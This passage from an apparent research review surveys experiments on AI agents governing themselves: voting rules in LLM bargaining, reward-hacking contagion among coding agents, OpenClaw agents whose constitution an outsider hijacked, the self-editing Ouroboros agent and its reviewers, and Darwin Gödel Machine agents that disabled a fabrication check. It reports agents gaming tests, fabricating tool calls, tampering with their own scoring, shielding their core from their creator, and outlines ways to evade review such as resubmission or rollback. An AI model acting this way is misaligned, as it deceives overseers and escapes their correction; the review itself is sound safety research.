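*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* compared majority rule with unanimity on the same set of games. One part used GPT-4.1 in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions, for 24 outcomes per rule. Each game had exactly one plan that would benefit all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and every one left at least one group worse off than if the vote had failed. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

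Unanimity protected the minority but wasted most of the possible agreements. A second part of the study, with Qwen3-Next-80B and a unanimity rule, traced this to the representative that chose the offer. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Group that made a request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
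| Fallback if the vote fails | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group's representative vetoed the offer, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer's group ended up with 41 when it could have had 57. An observer who saw only the voting record would blame the second representative for the deadlock, even though it had asked for a plan that would have helped everyone. A useful audit of a voting body therefore has to include the proposals that never reached the ballot.

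Across 60 games, proposers got a mutually beneficial plan passed six times. When the researchers showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. A proposer picking plans at random would have offered a beneficial one about half the time, so the extra information only brought the model up to chance. Voters were more reliable. The representative of the losing group voted against all 83 harmful offers across both conditions.

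Under majority rule, the greedy offer in the table would have passed 2 to 1 if every representative voted for its own group's interest. The proposer would have gained 36 points over the fallback by making the second group worse off, without hiding or misstating anything. Choosing the plan that gives its own group the most points hurts a proposer under unanimity but helps it under majority rule. The agents were instructed to get the most for their own groups, so a harmful majority deal is an expected use of the procedure unless the designers meant to protect minorities.

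### Scores and reviews in a market

An institution can also change behaviour through what it counts. *House Rules* (2026) describes an economy in which agents play poker, sell each other code and talk in a public channel. With the same cooperative prompt, agents made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours. The average fell to 2.5 without public reviews, and rose to 32.0 when purchases cost the buyer nothing but still earned the seller money.

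More purchases do not necessarily mean a healthier market, because if buying is free and sellers still get paid, two allies can enrich each other by trading worthless code. The summary of results doesn't establish that agents used this weakness in the payment rule.

The scoring of the poker tournament is harder to assess. When the score depended on placement, a pattern that the study calls extreme laddering appeared in 19 of 291 agent-runs. Shuffling the outcomes within each game would produce fewer than one such case. But shuffling also removes differences in skill, so the excess does not prove manipulation. The clearest sign of attempted manipulation is a single message. The market displayed each agent's model family, and one agent used this to invite another from its own family to coordinate, but got no answer.

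### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a shared institution can also learn from each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code that checked for that test's input and returned the expected answer. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6-luna.

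When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This is strong evidence of completed exploits, because a program could check whether the code passed the tests. Language models acting as blind readers then confirmed that the code broke the rule.

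Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated (34%). In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may work as permission, which a rejection takes away, but that the record still contains working code that gets past the test.

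*MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a similar failure of punishment. Agents competing for approval on a simulated social network chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after the network removed one of their posts, and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. This evidence is weaker because the agents most inclined to post harmful content would also have the most posts removed, so the comparison does not show that removals made agents behave worse.

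For bodies that rely on members to police each other, Vaid's results on warnings are the most useful. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. The channel also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record had almost no effect. A second warning reduced cheating further. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

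The pattern held in larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. It persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not.

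Suppose an agent in a self-governing body hides a clause in a bill, and the others notice and vote it down. If the bill stays in a public archive, later agents can read how the trick worked, and Vaid's results suggest that its defeat alone may not discourage them from copying it. The body could keep the full text for auditors and show members only the ruling and its reason, but members would then find it harder to check the auditors. Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. Reusing a hidden clause also takes more adaptation than copying a few lines of code, so Vaid's rates may not carry over to legislation.

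Peer policing also depends on which models the peers are. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed body might therefore benefit from including such a model, if that model can warn the others before a vote. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

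### What recurs across the experiments

The best-supported finding is that a written prohibition often fails when agents gain by breaking it. The anti-collusion constitution had no reliable effect on the firms. In Vaid's study, every agent had read the rule, and most broke it after seeing a cheat accepted. *Democracy-in-Silico* is evidence against this finding, but its charter was also backed by a veto, and it mainly measured what agents said. Rules that change payoffs or outcomes had larger effects in three unrelated settings: sanctions in the firms' market, the payment rule in the code market, and the voting threshold in bargaining. None of these results relies on a model to judge whether an agent behaved badly.

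Other effects have much less evidence behind them. Only one simulation links the structure of government to corruption, and its corruption labels came from a language model. The evidence that a mediator helps comes from one study, which never tested mediation separately. In *Law in Silico*, a single model played the company, the workers, the judge and the legislator, so the cat-and-mouse pattern may partly reflect how that model tends to portray companies and regulators. Vaid repeated the main result on contagion with several models, but only on programming problems with a faulty test.

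None of these studies reports an agent changing an amendment rule to its own advantage, and most gave agents no way to do so. Niranjani and colleagues came closest to allowing it, by letting agents rewrite every rule of conduct but not the voting procedure.

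## Agents that edit their own standing instructions

The simplest rule-making body is a single agent that reads a text file of instructions on every turn and may rewrite that file. No one else has to approve or read its changes. If the file contains the line "Ask the owner before emailing strangers" and the agent deletes it, the agent can email anyone from the next turn on without breaking a rule.

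When an agent can edit its own standing instructions, control over its rules depends on who can write to the file that holds them. An outsider who can persuade the agent to make an edit has as much power over those rules as the agent does. Most of the exploits in the earlier sections don't apply here, because there is no quorum to break or agenda to control.

### The files that hold the rules

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools and a store of files, so that it can run continuously as a personal assistant. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with access to email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break them. Plain text files hold each agent's identity, instructions and memory:

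| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | operating instructions, including rules of behaviour and priorities |
| SOUL.md | persona, tone and boundaries |
| IDENTITY.md | name and self-description |
| USER.md | facts about the user |
| TOOLS.md | notes on local tools |
| HEARTBEAT.md | a checklist for periodic check-ins |
| MEMORY.md | long-term memory, such as preferences and key decisions |

The agents could change all of these files. The research group's page, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, calls SOUL.md the "closest thing to a constitution" and notes that an edit needs no compilation or deployment.

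OpenClaw's documentation describes the files as user-editable, but its template for SOUL.md also invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The template adds the condition "If you change this file, tell the user", which gives the user notice of a change but no chance to approve it first. Because the condition is in SOUL.md itself, an agent could delete the condition, tell the user about the deletion, and then make further changes without telling anyone.

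A rule in a file has no effect unless it reaches the model. According to OpenClaw's *system prompt* documentation, the framework puts these files into the model's context on every turn. But Shapira and colleagues note that the framework truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters by default, so a rule can be missing from the context even though nobody deleted it. They also found that the framework loads MEMORY.md only in private sessions. If an agent records a rule only there, it may follow it with its owner but not in a group chat.

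Hermes Agent, a similar framework, loads its memory files once, at the start of a session. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, an edit made during the session is saved to disk immediately, but the model keeps using the earlier snapshot. An owner who is checking the files therefore has some time to catch a bad edit before the model uses it.

### A policy that never reached the file

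Two of the agents, Doug and Mira (not the Mira from *Emergence World*), agreed on a new rule after a researcher asked both of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they discussed the request on Discord, Doug warned that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests from then on.

Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. An OpenClaw agent keeps little between sessions except what is in its files, so Mira may not have followed the policy later. Another agent, Ash, declared more than a dozen times in one conversation that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. An agent's announcement of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is in force.

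The exchange between Doug and Mira made Mira more cautious, at least for the moment, but a less careful agent could loosen another agent's rules in the same way. Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should have this influence over each other, and whether an owner should have to approve changes to policies on critical behaviour.

### A constitution with an outside editor

In the most serious case of this kind, a researcher who did not own Ash and had no administrative authority over it persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash took standing rules from the document in later sessions. The researcher could still edit the document, and so could change Ash's rules without Ash or its owner noticing.

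The researcher then used this power to add harmful instructions. Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team, and sent unauthorised emails. It also tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Without being told to, it shared the constitution with other agents and explained it, which could have extended the researcher's influence to them.

Ash refused about half the time when the researcher reminded it to follow the constitution, but it eventually complied in every case. An agent that refuses half of all requests gives little protection against someone who can keep asking. If each answer were an independent coin toss, four requests would get at least one yes 94% of the time.

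This was a completed exploit. It was also a capture, as this report uses the term, because an outsider controlled the agent's rules for purposes its owner had not approved. But the exploiter was the researcher, who proposed the constitution, wrote the harmful instructions and asked Ash to act on them. Ash's behavior is evidence that an agent can fail to check where its rules come from, not that Ash wanted different rules.

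The set-up also made the exploit easier. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say strangers should not have direct access to an agent's communication channels. OpenClaw's security page limits its scope to one trust boundary per gateway, the program that connects an agent to its channels. The researchers instead let many people, some of them hostile, talk to the same agents, and gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not try to estimate how often they do.

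Following the advice would have kept this researcher away from Ash, but would not have given Ash a way to tell a legitimate rule from a planted one. A language model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same stream, which Shapira and colleagues consider a structural weakness. Agents can still reject crude attempts. In another test, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a message with fake authority tags, reasoning that such tags don't grant authority. The constitution may have been more persuasive because Ash helped write it, though the researchers did not test this.

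None of the sixteen case studies centres on an agent that rewrote its own instructions to escape a restriction. The agents had few occasions to do so because they acted mostly when people prompted them, and they usually asked for detailed directions even when told to act autonomously.

### Ouroboros and its reviewers

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite much more of itself, but other models have to review the changes. The agent edits its own harness, the program that supplies a language model's prompts, tools and memory. Each accepted change becomes part of the harness that runs later tasks.

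The owner sets the limits by choosing a mode. Light mode blocks all edits to the agent's own repository, the versioned store of its code and prompts. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent. Pro mode allows edits to the protected files too, if they pass review.

A change goes through four steps before it takes effect:

1. A program runs automatic checks, such as whether the version number is correct.
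2. It records a fingerprint of the exact change.
3. A panel of several models reviews the change against the agent's constitution.
4. The program checks the fingerprint again, and aborts if anything has changed since the review began.

The fingerprint prevents the agent from getting approval for one change and then making another. The tool-building procedure in *Emergence World* did not clearly prevent this. The panel also has a quorum, so the program cannot record a clean pass if too few reviewers respond, and the agent gains nothing from a reviewer's absence.

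The constitution is a numbered list of principles, and the agent cannot delete or demote the first five. One of them lets the agent rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile. Another requires several models to review its changes to itself. A third forbids it from using its agency to get around that review, and affirms the operator's authority to shut it down, roll it back or replace it. The harness loads the constitution in full on every task loop, so no rule is left out when the file grows too long.

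This is a form of entrenchment, but it has gaps. A ban on deleting or demoting a principle does not clearly prevent the agent from rewording one, and pro mode allows reviewed edits to protected files. A series of small edits that each look harmless to the panel could leave all five principles in place but weaken what they require.

The agent can also propose changes to the review itself. The constitution allows changes to the review's limits after a further check called plan review. The owner can weaken the review more directly by switching from the max setting to the low setting, which skips the step where an additional model examines how a change affects the whole repository.

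### What happened in 161 days

The longest publicly documented deployment of Ouroboros is an agent called Hope, which about 3,600 people had used by 6 August 2026. Users could suggest changes, but their public messages could not directly trigger the tools that commit code or edit the agent's identity. This gave them some influence over Hope's agenda, but Hope decided which suggestions to act on. For example, when users pointed out that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a reviewed fix.

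Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed attempts by Hope to edit itself and 1,085 commits that modified it. The reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of changes. These figures can't be combined into a single acceptance rate, because the block rate covers only a recent period and the constitution exempts some commits from review, such as those that restore an earlier reviewed version. If the block rate had applied to all 1,522 attempts, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits.

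The block rate suggests that the panel scrutinizes changes before approving them. But the published figures don't separate dangerous changes from ordinary bugs, so they can't show how well the panel protects the rules. They also don't show how often Hope revised and resubmitted a blocked change.

An agent might get a harmful change approved by resubmitting it. Suppose the panel rejects a harmful change 80% of the time. If each review were independent, an agent that submitted ten versions would get at least one approved 89% of the time. Reviewers would probably judge similar changes similarly, so the real figure would be lower. Limiting resubmissions, or requiring reviewers to see earlier rejections, would reduce the risk.

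Razzhigaev and colleagues report no attempt by Hope to weaken its review, and no recorded episode in which it resisted a shutdown. This is some evidence of good behaviour over five months, but it comes from one agent, and they describe no experiment designed to tempt Hope into doing either. They also warn that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent and the panel misread a change in the same way, they could weaken the review by accident.

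Hope changed part of its review machinery, apparently for a good reason. Its deep reviews of itself kept failing because they included more text than the model could take. Hope rewrote the code that selects the material, giving priority to files that many others depend on. These reviews may not use the same code as the panel that approves commits, but the repair illustrates how an agent can come to control what its reviewers see. An agent that wanted to hide a change could try to make a similar selection rule leave out the relevant file.

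### A protected core that changed

An earlier version of the constitution gave the operator less authority. Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros* README (2026), which documents that version, lists agency as a principle that takes priority in all conflicts. Its changelog records a revision intended to close four loopholes. After this revision, no command, even from the creator, could delete the agent's "identity core", which included the constitution. By August, the constitution affirmed the operator's right to shut down, roll back and replace the agent.

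The README does not identify who started the earlier revision. If the agent did, the revision would look like an attempt to keep the person who ran it from changing its identity, but if Razzhigaev did, it was a design choice. Either way, some human control remained, because the owner could still stop every process with an emergency command.

Claude Opus 4.6, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the revision and approved it, so review by several models does not by itself protect an operator's authority. If reviewers judge a change by the existing constitution, and that constitution puts the agent's agency first, they may have no reason to object to a rule that limits the agent's creator.

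The change between the two versions also means that somebody could revise even principles described as "untouchable". This revision strengthened the operator's position, but another made the same way could weaken it.

### Who has the last word

Ouroboros keeps some controls outside the part of the system that the agent edits. A separate supervisor program reads the operator's emergency stop command before the agent can process it, then ends all the agent's processes. The agent's ordinary tools can't raise its spending limit. The operator also controls which models the system uses, through a private channel. If the agent controlled this, it could choose which models vote on its review panel.

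The two systems compare as follows:

| | OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* | Ouroboros in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | the agent or its owner; in Ash's case, also an outsider | mainly the agent, sometimes after suggestions from the public |
| Who reviews it | nobody has to | a panel of several models, with an additional reviewer in max mode |
| Who can reverse it | the agent, by editing the file again, or the owner | the operator, or an automatic rollback after a crash |
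| Whether the review rule is editable | there is no review rule | yes, after plan review |
| Who has final authority | the owner, who controls the machine and the agent's permissions | the operator, through the supervisor |

Being able to reverse a change helps only if someone notices that the change was harmful. Shapira and colleagues published a timeline of every edit Ash made to its text files, and Ouroboros keeps its code in a version history. But Ash's edit history alone would not have revealed the later changes to the constitution, because the researcher made them in a document outside Ash's files.

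Rollback can create its own weakness because Ouroboros does not require a new review to restore an earlier approved version. If an operator tightened the rules in June, restoring the May version would undo the change. An agent that could trigger a rollback, perhaps by causing a crash, might use this to remove a restriction. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report Hope doing so. Keeping the current rules when the code rolls back would prevent this kind of evasion.

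Ouroboros also has no obvious review process for memory like the one it has for commits. Its panel examines changes to the repository, but an agent can also act on what it remembers from a conversation. Ash's constitution gained its influence this way, without any change to the program that ran Ash. Even if a system reviews every line of code, an agent could still add a new rule by saving it as a memory and later treating it as an instruction.

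## Agents that change the measure of their own success

An agent can change what it is allowed to do by editing its instructions. If it instead edits its goal, or the program that scores it, it changes what counts as success. For example, an agent assigned to preserve fish could then be scored as successful without preserving any.

Whether an agent has a reason to change the measure of its own success depends on how it judges the future. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goal, because later versions of the system are more likely to achieve the goal if they share it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

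### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

At each step in this model, the agent acts on the world and also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to what has happened so far. The agent multiplies each number it expects in the future by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later steps count for less. It then adds up the results.

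The agents differ in which utility function they use to judge future events and in whether they foresee that a new goal would change their behaviour.

| Agent | Value of a plan at step *t* | Behaviour it predicts after a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)] | the same as before |
| Ignorant | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] | the same as before |
| Realistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] | whatever the new goal leads it to do |

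E is the expected value, *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, and the sum runs over every step from *t* onwards. The agent's present utility function is *u*ₜ, and *u*ₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after step *k*.

A hedonistic agent has a reason to change its goal. By picking a utility function that always returns 1, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. It would still have this reason if it had the realistic agent's foresight. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting utility.

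An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present goal but expects to behave the same way after any modification. It therefore sees no reason to seek or avoid changes to its goal, even harmful changes, and may damage itself by accident.

Only the realistic agent is safe, because it can predict that a later self with a different goal would do less to achieve its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, its behaviour stays optimal by its original utility function through every modification it makes. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster.

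In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent, which judges the future by the utility function it will have then, uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic agent, which judges the future by its current utility function, doesn't use the bug because it would win fewer games afterward.

The proof assumes that the agent always picks the best available action and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's goals and beliefs don't depend on self-modification itself, so the designers don't have to write a penalty for it into the utility function.

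### A constant score for the lake

An agent might guard a lake and be scored on the number of fish preserved. An amendment would replace that score with a constant 100. If the agent keeps the old score, it continues to guard the lake and ten fish survive. If it adopts the new one, it no longer has a reason to guard the lake, and the stock falls to six.

| Decision | Real stock | Judged by the present score | Judged by the score in force afterwards |
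|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "fish preserved" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt a constant 100 | 6 | 6 | 100 |

The hedonistic agent compares 100 with 10 and adopts the amendment, and would do so even if every fish died. The realistic agent compares 6 with 10 and refuses, and would also refuse if the amendment reduced the stock by only one fish. The ignorant agent expects to keep guarding the lake under either score, so it predicts a stock of 10 in both cases and may adopt or refuse the amendment.

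An observer can't tell whether an agent is realistic or hedonistic just from seeing that it changed its score. Suppose the agent guards the lake badly, and adopting a score based on mended nets would improve its work enough to raise the stock to 12 fish, but the new score would be only 3. The realistic agent adopts this amendment because 12 fish are better than 10 by its present score, while the hedonistic agent refuses it because 3 is less than 10. An agent that already chose perfectly, as the proof requires, would never have this much to gain. A researcher could therefore distinguish the two kinds by offering an agent both amendments and seeing which one it takes.

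### When the scored agents vote

In a version with five agents, who share the lake and the score, a simple majority decides whether to adopt the constant 100. It passes unanimously if all five agents are hedonistic and fails unanimously if all five are realistic. With three hedonistic agents and two realistic ones, it passes 3 to 2, but it would fail if four votes were required.

The outcome depends on whether the vote changes only the official score or also what the agents want. If the two realistic agents still want fish, they can propose a repeal every season and will win as soon as one other member joins them. But the developers might train the agents on the official score, so that it becomes their goal. Under a constant score, a lake with ten fish is no better than a lake with six, so the realistic agents no longer have a reason to vote for repeal. The hedonistic agents have a reason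 to vote against it, since the old score could never give them 100.

The constant score, which everyone always meets, is then self-stable in Barberà and Jackson's sense, because no member prefers a replacement. It therefore doesn't need protection like the nine-vote rule that the bloc needed to keep its gains after raising its own catch limits.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might leave its goal alone and reprogram the chessboard to report wins. Similarly, an agent at the lake could keep "fish preserved" as its score and feed false readings to the fish counter. Most of the experiments below involve this kind of tampering with information, so they don't test the theorem directly.

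The realistic agent's resistance to changing its goal is also a problem if the goal is wrong. If the designers discover that the agent's score counts dead fish, the agent will resist the correction, because the corrected score is worse when judged by the present one. Five such agents voting on the correction would reject it 5 to 0. If the designers meant the agent's goal to change as it learned, the agent would have an incentive to stop learning so that its goal stayed the same.

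Perfect choice is another strong assumption. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered realistic agents that may pick an option up to ε worse than the best. By step *t*, the most that such an agent can lose through self-modification is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step and reaches 10, the most the agent could have gained, by step 67.

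The loss can grow because discounting makes later harm count for less. At γ = 0.9, a modification that loses one unit of value 44 steps from now counts as a loss of only 0.0097 today. An agent that overlooks differences smaller than 0.01 may accept it. Rehm's voters also approved a removal more readily when it came later, though nobody has shown that discounting was the reason.

Mistaken goals do less damage in this model. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε = 0.01, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, and the loss doesn't grow over time. All these figures are worst cases and assume that no human corrects the agent.

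### From flattery to tampering

The best-known early experiment with language models is Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which tested whether models that had learned simple gaming, such as flattery, would go on to tamper with their own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some did, but at a rate below 1% in environments held out from training. Retraining did not eliminate the behaviour. The review, which covers models up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for reward hacking, a broader category, as "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

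In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave models a much easier way to cheat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. A third condition used the outside measure without self-grading.

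When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but externally measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading. The model had largely stopped optimising for good summaries. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where its accuracy stayed at 0.75.

Comparing the two self-grading conditions helps separate cheating from overconfidence. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades didn't set the reward and by about 0.92 when they did. The models were therefore already overconfident, and control over the reward made the gap much larger. Some of the increase reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades.

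These exploits succeeded, but they were simple. The designers let the model grade itself and training rewarded high grades, so the model didn't need to understand the scoring process or plan to corrupt it. Both models are also small by current standards. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

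Newer models can show a gap between their score and how well they do the intended task, even without special training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of classic test environments into text. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also interfere with its own view of them, so that dry plants look watered. GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 13.26 but scored only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

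The gap is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini tried to fool the measure, because the prompts did not tell the models what the task was. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not resisting a shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for something to collect. In a boat-racing environment, stating the task raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the task.

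Access to the reward can also keep an agent from learning a task it would otherwise have learned. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning agent with an internal reward solved a door-and-key puzzle in all 20 runs. When the researchers added a free reset action to test for tampering, it solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20. They called the result "wireheading-like", but an agent met their criterion if it pressed the reset more than once per episode, which they admit is easy to do in a long episode that is failing anyway.

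### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a search program that produces coding agents able to rewrite their own code. It starts with a single agent. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The program then tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%.

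In a separate case study, the researchers used the same method to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and a fake result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

To detect fabricated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model had copied the format of a tool call instead of making one. On each of three tasks, an agent earned up to one point for having no fabrications. If it had none, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model.

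Over 150 rounds, the search produced two promising agents. Agent 96 averaged 1.67 by improving the logs and filtering out fabricated calls. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had replaced the markers with a different record format, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still fabricate tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

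This is a completed exploit, because the score rose to its maximum and the problem remained. The evidence that the agent intended to deceive anyone is weaker. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which is a routine programming change. The researchers found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions, but they don't report the rates.

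Such a change can spread without anyone intending it. The search program ranks each new agent by the score it gets after its modification, much as a hedonistic agent judges a change of goal by the goal it will have afterwards. An accidental edit that stops the check from detecting problems is therefore scored as a large improvement, and the edited agent becomes a likely parent for later agents.

### An audit of self-improving agents

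*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looks for similar edits in the public records of five systems. In its example of a tampered change, most edits are harmless, but two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it, a real-world case similar to the constant 100.

To find an auditor that could spot such lines, they planted pairs of edits in real code changes. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit at the same place with the same apparent purpose. They then chose GPT 5.6 Luna to examine the real runs. It had located 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

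| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The percentages may be inaccurate, because a single round can contain many edits and the auditor can wrongly flag any of them. If a clean round had ten edits and the auditor had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would report tampering in 48% of clean rounds. The real rate is probably lower, since the researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering and most real edits would not. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases. The differences between systems are more informative than each system's own percentage, though systems that make larger changes per round would also draw more false alarms.

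The definition also broadly covers missing components, wrong attribution of results and unauthorised access, as well as false scores, regardless of intent or whether an edit helped the agent. This may be why Zhang and colleagues could report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. Much of that system's improvement was also real. The best agent from its SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on a benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

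In the audit's most worrying result, the final best agents still carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some dated from the first ten rounds and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. Selection by score did not remove them, and it favours any edit that inflates the score. A self-governing body could have the same difficulty with a bad scoring rule, because it would judge the rule by results that the rule itself produced.

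### Testing a new measure against a fixed one

One possible answer is to judge a new measure against something it can't affect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes freezing a set of candidates and scoring them with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference. At the lake, the candidates could be two recorded seasons, one that ended with ten fish and one that ended with six. The old evaluator and an independent count both give 10 and 6. The new evaluator gives 100 for both, so it can't be used to tell a good season from a bad one.

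*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that replaces its own evaluators. Coding agents improve alongside the AI reviewers that help grade them. Each reviewer stays fixed for a period, while challengers compete on a separate set of patches that people had already accepted or rejected. A challenger replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on that set, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

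The best agent from this search passed 82.1% of held-out programming tasks, compared with 75.0% for one from a search with a fixed evaluator. Letting a system change its own measure can therefore produce better agents. The protection depends on agents not being able to edit the reference set or the program that makes the comparison. The researchers kept both fixed.

A reference set also protects only what it covers. When the system graded scientific papers, human accept-or-reject decisions did not stop it from favouring AI-written work. The researchers had to add AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had wrongly accepted, and reward new reviewers for rejecting them. Similarly, a scoring rule could match a fish count perfectly and still let the agents pollute the lake.

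### What a vote adds

Agents can change the standard they have to meet by tampering or by voting, but a vote needs the consent of others. Agent 114's edit needed nobody's approval, and the search program then ranked the agent by the score the edit had corrupted. In a five-member body that decides by simple majority, an agent needs two votes besides its own.

None of the tampering experiments tested whether an agent could get those votes, honestly or by cheating, because none had voters. A model that can disable a check in a log file may be poor at winning a vote, and a model that inflates its own grade in training may have no tendency to rig one. Even when an agent succeeds in exploiting a score, that is therefore not evidence that it would win or rig a vote.

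Requiring voters' consent to a change also protects less than it seems when every voter gains from it. Setting the score to a constant 100 raises it for all five agents at the lake, so none of them has to deceive another. The change harms the fish and their owners, who have no vote.

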